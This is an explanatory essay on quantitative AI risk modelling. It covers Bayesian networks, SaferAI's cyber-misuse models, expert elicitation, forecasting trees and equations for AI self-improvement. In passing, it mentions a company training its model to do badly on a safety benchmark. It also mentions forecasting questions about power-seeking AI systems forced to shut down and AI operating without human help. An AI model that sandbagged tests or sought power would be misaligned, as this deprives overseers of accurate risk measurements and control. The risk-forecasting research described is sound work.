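For example, suppose that a serious incident has a 40% chance of leading a government to adopt licensing, a public campaign 20%, and a similar law abroad 30%, with a leak of 5% for unlisted causes. If all three are present, the probability of licensing is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 68%. With only the incident, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 43%. An expert asked how likely licensing is after an incident alone might well say 43%, since she would be allowing for unlisted causes. If the modeller then entered 43% instead of 40% as the incident's own chance of leading to licensing, the model would count the leak twice.

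Noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own, that no cause makes the effect less likely, and that causes fail independently of one another. Politics often breaks all of these assumptions. A campaign may achieve nothing until an incident draws attention to it. Industry lobbying makes licensing less likely. A deadlocked parliament would prevent the incident, the campaign and the foreign law from leading to licensing. A careful modeller would use noisy-OR where causes are alternatives and write out the full conditional probability table where they interact.

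### SaferAI's nine cyber-risk models

The most fully worked-out use of these methods for AI risk comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state espionage. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Two pairs contain scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

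Every model has the same four risk factors, and their product is the expected loss per year:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an example with invented numbers, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $50,000 of damage. Expected losses are $5 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, losses would roughly double, because the increases multiply.

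The probability of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that an attack fails if any step fails. They ask for the probability of each step given success at the one before. These probabilities are enough to calculate how often whole attacks succeed, provided that success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. As with Carlsmith's chain, most of the full table is missing, so the network can't be used to calculate every probability involving its variables, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another has failed. Where any one of several methods is enough, the models combine their probabilities with the formula P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which is what noisy-OR gives for two causes without a leak.

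Evidence about AI enters through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The researchers used two, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 cybersecurity tasks. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest one it could complete. The risk factors depend on that result. This partly answers the complaint that people wrongly judge steps to be independent. An AI system that can do hard tasks will probably help with several steps of an attack, and since all the steps depend on benchmark results, their probabilities rise together.

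However, the arrows from the benchmarks to the risk factors are not causal. As in the example of the company that trains its model to pass a safety test, training a model only to do badly on Cybench would lower the calculated risk but not the real one. The risk models are suited to estimating risk from test results that haven't been gamed. To estimate a safeguard's effect, an analyst would have to add a variable for it. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system, which the current risk models set at 100%.

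Each model has three settings. The baseline has little or no useful AI. The "state of the art" setting gives attackers the best AI systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's coding agent 12.5% of BountyBench. In the "saturated" setting, AI can do every task in both benchmarks.

### From estimates to a distribution

For each risk factor and each level of AI ability, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer program fits a probability curve to these answers. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation:

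1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It draws a value for every risk factor from that expert's curves.
3. It multiplies the values to get a yearly loss.
4. It repeats this many times and records how often each size of loss comes up.

Taking all the values in a run from the same expert keeps her estimates together. If she is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and the damage they do, some runs will combine her high estimates for both, and the range of possible losses will be wider than if the program mixed different experts' answers.

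Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached supplied estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. They took part in a Delphi study that followed the IDEA protocol, which has two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. With ten risk factors and five levels of difficulty, a round could require 50 estimates from each person, though the researchers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

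The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI system became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI would do, but some of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers also suggested fatigue or confusion. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for the same factor, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability.

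### Simulated experts

Filling in all nine models would have taken thousands of estimates, so the researchers also used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and prompted it to answer as each one. Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware model, so the researchers could compare the two groups directly.

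The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies factors together. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about eleven times smaller. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

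The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did and were less uncertain, especially about very capable AI. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since all five were the same language model with different instructions. They sometimes judged that an AI system able to do a harder task would add less risk than one that could do only easier tasks. This should be impossible, because the researchers stated in the prompts that the more capable system could do the easier tasks too. The researchers suggest that the language model's judgment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking.

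None of this shows which group is more accurate, since nobody knows the true values. But the human experts worked on only one of the nine models. For the other eight, only simulated experts estimated AI's effect, and one human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values.

### Added risk in seven of nine scenarios

At the October 2025 level of AI, the calculated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Risk rose further in the saturated setting. The increases came mostly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and mostly from a higher success rate or greater damage in others.

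The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the models showed AI reducing the risk. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found another cause in the ranges the simulated experts gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. That alone can lower an average.

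Suppose, for example, that the most likely number of attackers without AI is 20, with limits of 10 and 150. The curve the researchers use for quantities has a mean of (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6, which here is 40. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 22, with limits of 15 and 35, the mean falls to 23. In the model, AI therefore cuts the number of attackers by nearly half, even though the expert thinks AI slightly increases it.

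The count of seven also needs some caution in the other direction. The researchers selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it is not surprising that most show added risk. The models also leave out any improvement in defences, and the state-of-the-art results describe AI systems that are now about a year old.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems right for large differences within a scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios much more than others. A stronger reason to publish the numbers is that other people can dispute them one at a time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for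 Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute, while a prediction of ten times the damage would be visibly wrong if yearly losses stayed flat.

### Using a network to set a limit

AI companies publish thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber attacks and found that most were yes-or-no tests of ability, with undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many compared a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with a world without AI, so each small step could look acceptable while the total risk grew. A few contained numbers. For instance, the developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what certain attacks cost an expert attacker.

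Jackson and colleagues propose replacing such tests with a Bayesian network whose variables would cover what AI systems can do, how attackers behave and how well defences work. The final variable would give the probabilities that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and analysts would update these probabilities as test results and incident reports came in. Their example is a small network for phishing, in which the quality of AI-written messages and the effectiveness of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

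Jackson and colleagues' approach is more ambitious than SaferAI's but much less complete. It includes defences, which SaferAI leaves out, and is meant to let analysts start from an intolerable outcome and work back to its likely causes, which SaferAI's partly filled tables don't allow. But the phishing network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning a test result into a probability. SaferAI tried to fill that gap with experts. Jackson and colleagues also cite SaferAI's modelling as useful but heavily simplified, because each step of an attack can only succeed or fail.

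Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide what it should measure. Suppose that each year one AI system is certain to cause $100 million of damage, while another has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion and otherwise causes none. Their expected losses are the same, so a limit on expected loss would treat them alike, but a rule that allows at most a 0.5% chance of losses above $1 billion would stop only the second. SaferAI's models are better suited to the first kind of limit, since Murray and colleagues say that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly. A network can't determine which limit is right or how strict it should be, because that depends on what a society will tolerate, as Jackson and colleagues also say.

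### Loops

Defences are difficult to add to these models partly because they change in response to attacks. More attacks lead companies to spend more on security, which reduces attacks, and spending may then fall again. An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent this feedback loop.

Suppose that the chance of strong defences is 80% when attacks are frequent and 20% when they are rare, while the chance of frequent attacks is 30% when defences are strong and 70% when they are weak. Under the first pair of probabilities, frequent attacks and strong defences tend to occur together, but under the second they tend to occur apart, so no set of probabilities for the four combinations can satisfy both pairs. The usual method of multiplying one entry from each table also fails, because the four products add up to 0.76 instead of 1.

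The contradiction disappears once the variables have dates. Attacks in 2026 affect defences in 2027, which affect attacks in 2028, and so on. Every arrow now points forward in time, so the graph has no loop. Modellers call this dated graph a dynamic Bayesian network, and they call making the dated copies "unrolling the loop". Suppose attacks are frequent in 2026 and strong defences in 2027 therefore have a probability of 80%. If frequent attacks have a 30% chance after strong defences and a 70% chance after weak ones, their probability in 2028 is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. By 2030 it rises back to 53%, because less frequent attacks in 2028 make strong defences in 2029 less likely. Forrester found the same kind of swing in General Electric's hiring.

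Unrolling a network over ten years, with one step per year, turns ten variables into a hundred. Modellers usually keep the work manageable by using the same probability tables for every year, which assumes that the relationships between variables don't change. They also have to choose a time step, which can become too long if a feedback loop speeds up. If AI shortened a cycle of AI research from a year to a month, a network with yearly steps would show one cycle per year instead of twelve.

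## Getting structure and numbers from experts

Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with AI systems that don't exist yet, so people who model AI risk have to ask specialists for most of their probabilities. Other fields also use this method, called expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

Experts can help identify which variables matter and how they are connected, and then estimate how strong the connections are. An interviewer might start by asking a specialist what could happen by 2030 that would make a serious AI accident more likely, and ask for probabilities only after they agree on a list of events and the causal arrows between them. Averaging several experts' probabilities can reduce errors, since one expert's may be too high and another's too low, but it can't add a variable that nobody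 mentioned.

### The IDEA protocol

Modellers who already have a structure often collect the numbers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Before using it in the ransomware study described above, SaferAI tried it on a single step of another attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot.

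In their scenario, criminals send targeted fraudulent emails to a large American company, get into its systems and install malware. The researchers wanted to know how the chance of producing and deploying working malware depends on the language model the criminals use. They chose five tasks from the Cybench benchmark, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest task their language model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

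The experts worked online in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task:

1. Investigate: each expert read about the task and entered a first estimate, with a short reason if she wished (7.5 minutes).
2. Discuss: the experts looked at the other estimates in their group and talked about them with a moderator (5 minutes). The aim was to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they didn't have to agree.
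3. Estimate: each expert gave a final figure (2.5 minutes).
4. Aggregate: afterwards, the researchers averaged the final figures and fitted a curve through the averages.

The discussion could change an expert's estimate substantially. On the easiest task, one expert first put the criminals' chance of success at 75%, while the other two in the group put it at about 25%. After five minutes of discussion, the first expert lowered the estimate to 30%.

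The final estimates implied that the language models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Much of the second range's width comes from a disagreement between the two groups. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. The other thought Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas writing real malware means handling many connected problems at once.

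This dispute is about what the benchmark measures, so more careful estimates would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that compare how well people do the real work with and without AI. Their own figures are also fragile. Eleven of the twenty experts they invited accepted, seven answered for every task, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the tasks would be an easy way to check how much the order mattered.

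### Weighting experts by their test results

A plain average gives every expert the same influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. If she is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest.

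Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose an expert's four counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so that 16 of the 20 answers fall between her lowest and highest values. Her score is about 0.62. An expert whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 has 12 answers within her limits and scores about 0.006. The analyst then multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't get a large weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold gets no weight.

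The method depends on test questions that require the same skill as the real ones. For cyber attacks, an analyst could ask experts about last year's ransomware payments. Human extinction has no past cases to ask about, and an expert who knows a lot about ransomware payments may be no better than others at judging whether an AI system would seek power.

Knowing a subject is also different from being able to put probabilities on it. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal (2025) argue that skilled generalist forecasters often beat specialists because they turn what little they know into better probabilities. If so, it makes sense for specialists to propose the variables and for forecasters to provide most of the probabilities.

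### Interviews that produce a tree

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's trial of this division of labour, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good forecasting record.

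Each interview lasted about an hour. After giving a probability of extinction, the interviewee suggested events that would raise it a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by a first date, usually 2030. The interviewee chose the best event, made it more specific and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They then did the same for two later dates, with each event following from the one before. The result was a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which events branch out over time towards the main question. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

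A separate team turned the suggestions, sometimes awkwardly, into 75 questions that events could settle. For example, one expert suggested the development of AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, as Carlsmith defined it. The resulting question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. Other questions had long lists of conditions. One resolves as yes if AI systems in some country do any of several things by 2030, such as freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

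### Measuring what an answer is worth

To compare the questions, the institute calculated the value of information that each one had for the forecast of extinction. Let U be extinction and C be the event that a question asks about. The change from an old probability q to a new probability p has a size given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

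D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The value of information is the average size of the change over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Suppose C has a 20% chance of happening, and the probability of U is 10% if C happens and 2% if it doesn't. The current probability of U is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6%. With base-2 logarithms, moving from 3.6% to 10% is a change of 0.0582 bits, and moving to 2% is a change of 0.0063 bits. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0582 + 0.8 × 0.0063, or 0.0167 bits.

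That number means little by itself, partly because someone who is already nearly certain about U has little left to learn. The institute therefore divides it by the most anyone could learn, which is the value of being told whether U happens:

maximum = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Here the maximum is 0.2236 bits, so learning whether C happens is expected to remove 7.5% of the uncertainty about U. Unlike the raw value, this percentage is the same whatever the base of the logarithm. The code that Hickman and Agrawal published uses base 10 but labels its result as bits, so it would give 0.0050 for this question instead of 0.0167.

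### Nine times as informative

The institute asked eight superforecasters, all sceptical about AI risk, to spend about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. It then chose a smaller set for fuller ratings, which took about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk rated random selections from a slightly smaller set. The table shows some of the results as average percentages of the maximum value of information.

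| Question | Source | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response does little to reduce the risk | interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that sought power by 2050 | interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
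| Experts judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical to make | interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended | interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030 | platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |

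For the superforecasters, interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions with the same deadline (p = .025, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative). For questions with later deadlines, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

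The ninefold figure may overstate the advantage of interviewing experts. The researchers picked most of the 13 interview questions because those questions had scored well in the quick round, in a few cases with the same superforecasters and in others with colleagues standing in for the experts. They picked the platform questions for their popularity, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms don't try to maximise the value of information.

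One unusual answer also has a large effect on the result. A superforecaster gave AI systems only a 0.5% chance of cutting people off from basics by 2030, but said that if it happened he would raise his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for him, but averaged only about 0.5% for the other seven. Without his answer, the average for the near-term interview questions would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, and the ninefold advantage would be closer to sixfold.

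The comparison might also differ for the experts, who rated only two platform questions. One of these, on AI matching human intelligence by 2040, was the third most informative of the 13 questions they saw. The quick round was also a poor guide to the experts' views, because the colleagues standing in for them were only guessing. The experts' second most informative near-term question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half. Some of the discarded questions may therefore have been better than those the researchers kept.

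The ratings above treat each question separately. To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four dangerous events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. This took so much work that the institute didn't ask the experts to do it.

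### When people who disagree look for cruxes

In a related project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two camps disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which the institute summarised on LessWrong, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Each side had 11 people. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

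The sceptical group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also reports mixed results among scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described a change of beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

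The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could bring the two sides closer. The best one concerned tests of whether AI systems can operate and survive without human help. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

This seems very little, but a question can matter to both sides without bringing them closer. To illustrate an informative question, the institute describes a concerned participant at 25% who would move to 6.2% if an event happened and 29.7% if it didn't, and a sceptic at 1% who would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Each gives their event a 20% chance. If they were talking about the same event, the gap between them would be 2.8 points if it happened and 29.3 points if it didn't. Weighted by those chances, the average gap is 24 points, the same as before.

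A consistent person's possible future forecasts must average out to her current one, so if two people agree on how likely an event is, the expected gap between their forecasts can't shrink. It can shrink if they disagree about that probability. Suppose a concerned participant thinks an event has a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 35% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic thinks the event has a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would be 29.5 points after the event and 14.5 points without it. With a compromise probability of 25% for the event, the expected gap falls from 24 points to about 18.

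The best question's small effect fits the institute's broader finding that different expectations about 2030 explain little of the disagreement. The two sides differed more about how soon AI will far surpass humans, how difficult it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Their forecasts were closer for longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or greatly reduce the population or human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

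### Exchanging trees

The adversarial collaboration compared people by how they answered the same questions. Hickman and Agrawal think this can miss disagreements about which questions to ask. In their example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, so questions about how governments would handle two different crises seem almost the same to him. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately and needs both questions. A shared tree with only one of the questions would leave out something Bernice cares about, but including both might lead Arjun to count the same consideration twice.

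They suggest that Arjun and Bernice each put their own probabilities into the other's tree. If Arjun's result is close to Bernice's final forecast, his original tree may have left out something important. If it is close to his own original forecast, the two of them probably disagree about the probabilities. Correcting someone else's tree is also easier than drawing one from scratch.

Nobody has yet reported a proper test of exchanging trees. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Hickman and Agrawal ran a session in which half the participants wrote crux questions about same-sex marriage in 2050 and the other half rated them. But the session tested how well people write questions, and the participants didn't exchange trees.

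### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance. She then gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens. Her last two answers imply a 2% chance that both happen, which is impossible if the total chance of extinction is only 1%. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study often made this mistake at first.

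The institute's survey software checked for such contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers. But if the same person raised her overall estimate to 2% and lowered the 10% to 9.9%, her answers would pass the check while implying a risk of only 0.025% if the event didn't happen, which she might not believe. A better survey would show her this implied figure before she moved on. The institute did something similar in the survey on combinations of events, where it showed people the overall probability of extinction that their 16 answers implied. Two of the seven forecasters ended up with overall estimates about four times as high as those they had given several months earlier. Going through the combinations may have changed their minds, but so may news about AI in the meantime.

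Hickman and Agrawal prefer to keep contradictions between a person's estimates. If someone puts a risk at 10%, thinks about an event and then gives answers that imply 13%, Hickman and Agrawal take the change as a sign that the event is informative. Their formula compares the new answers with the original 10%, so it can give an event a positive value even when the person says the risk would be 13% whether or not the event happened. In that case, thinking about the event changed the person's estimate, but learning whether it happens would not change it further. An analyst choosing which events to watch should use the consistent figures and keep the original 10% only as a record of how the person's view changed.

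### The wording of the question

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do everything humans can. It asks some of them how likely this is within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20, and asks others in which year the probability will reach a fixed level, such as 50%. Researchers given fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates, although someone with consistent beliefs would imply the same dates either way.

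AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one version of the question, fits a curve to each person's answers and averages across both groups. This keeps one version from deciding the result, but it doesn't show which version is closer to the truth. In an interview, it would be better to ask both versions. If a researcher says the chance will reach 50% in 2045 but also gives a 30% chance by 2045, the interviewer can show her the conflict and let her resolve it.

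How a survey describes the event can matter even more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the survey asked about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

Two similar questions should sometimes have different answers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a die whose sides are partly unknown. One side has a star and three others might. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident she can be of rolling a star, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. An elicitor who asks only for "the chance of a star" may get either answer, depending on how the expert interprets the question.

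A question can also combine two very different futures. The concerned experts' estimates of extinction risk rose by about half on average if there was no capable and aligned AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' estimates fell by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were imagining a world without any highly capable AI, which would be safe. Forecasters could instead be asked whether highly capable AI exists and, separately, whether it is aligned if it does, which would make this clear. The institute's question writers tried to catch problems like this by imagining cases in which a question would resolve as yes for the wrong reason.

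### Reading a conditional forecast as an effect

In the conditional trees study, the concerned experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 than if they didn't. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. Such a shutdown would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The experts' numbers combine the two effects, just as the conditional forecast in the licensing example combined the benefit of licensing with the bad news that an incident had probably happened.

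McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal or ask the experts which ones were. This is fine for choosing what to watch, because a good warning sign doesn't have to be a cause. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether people they respected would change their minds. But a policymaker who used the trees to choose what to change could easily pick something that doesn't affect the outcome.

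One remedy is to ask experts for separate probabilities for each value of the common cause, then weight them as in the licensing example. But this works only for common causes that someone has thought to include.

Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus describes other options, such as conditioning forecasts on policies that a government has credibly committed to. If a government promises now to introduce licensing in 2028 whatever happens, forecasters could infer little from the licensing about whether there has been an incident by then. They may still learn something about the government, since one that makes such a promise may also be more careful in other ways.

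Another option is to add a short-term result between the policy and the final outcome. Forecasters might predict how licensing would affect the number of accidents by 2029, and how that number would affect large-scale harm by 2032. The nearer result is easier to check, but the second forecast can bring back the original problem. For example, if licensing requires companies to report accidents, the reported number could rise without AI becoming more dangerous.

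Chevalier also suggests asking forecasters directly how much a policy would change an outcome. This avoids confusing evidence with effects, but no event can fully settle the question, because nobody will see both the world with the policy and the world without it. Metaculus could still combine the answers and give more weight to people who have done well on ordinary forecasts, but their record on those forecasts can't show whether they are also better at judging causes.

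## Simulating AI progress with equations and feedback

If AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems, better AI leads to faster research, which leads to better AI. This loop is awkward to unroll in a Bayesian network when the loop speeds up, so many modellers write equations for how fast each quantity is changing. A computer takes today's values, calculates how much each one changes over a short step, such as a day, adds the changes and repeats. Forrester simulated General Electric's hiring by hand in much the same way. Simulation is useful because people tend to misjudge compounding growth, and because a small change in the equation can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

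### One equation for the loop

Let S be the level of AI software. S doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power (compute). One way to measure S is to track the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means S doubled about every nine months.

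They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, the growth rate of S depends on research effort, E, and on how far S has already risen:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. If β is 1, the growth rate for the same effort halves each time S doubles.

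Suppose a fixed number of humans do all the research and β is 1. Each doubling of S then takes twice as long as the one before, so steady progress requires a growing workforce. Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When S doubles, the developer can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

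With β still at 1, doubling S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − 1). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − λ) times as long as the last. This factor is 0.87 if λ is 1.2 and 1.15 if λ is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
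| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

After one year, the three cases look almost the same and would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. When λ is 1.2, S grows by 5.4% a month at the start and by 6.2% a month after the first doubling. When λ is 0.8, it grows by 6.2% a month at the start and by 5.4% a month after the first doubling. However, ten doublings take three and a half times as long when λ is 0.8 as when it is 1.2.

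If λ stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Real software can't improve without limit, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They are more interested in a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds human researchers or computers. In the equation above, this happens whenever λ is greater than β.

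Their diagrams closely resemble the causal graphs in earlier sections, but can contain loops because they distinguish a quantity that accumulates, such as S, from its current rate of change. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect when its cause rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In their basic model, progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1.

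### What a compute bottleneck changes

AI systems that do research need compute for their experiments as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If experiments are a separate input to research, doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the research effort.

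A common way to write this is

E = (AI labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1 − α)

If α is 0.5 and the compute for experiments is fixed, doubling AI labour raises effort by only 41%. This effectively halves the exponent λ in the equation for S, from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling of S then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down instead of accelerating. With λ at 1.2, the loop accelerates only if α is above 0.83.

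Even this formula may overestimate progress, because it lets labour replace experiments without limit. If some discoveries need a certain number of experiments whoever designs them, effort eventually stops growing, and each further doubling of S takes twice as long as the one before, as it did with a fixed human workforce. However, companies keep buying chips, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which may keep the bottleneck from getting worse.

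There is little evidence on how far labour can replace compute, which is one of the main cruxes in this debate. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate it from price changes was inconclusive. A company could estimate it by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. The cheapest method they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

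Software can have bottlenecks of its own. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8, and it could never more than double unless the other process also improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

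### From the Full Takeoff Model to GATE

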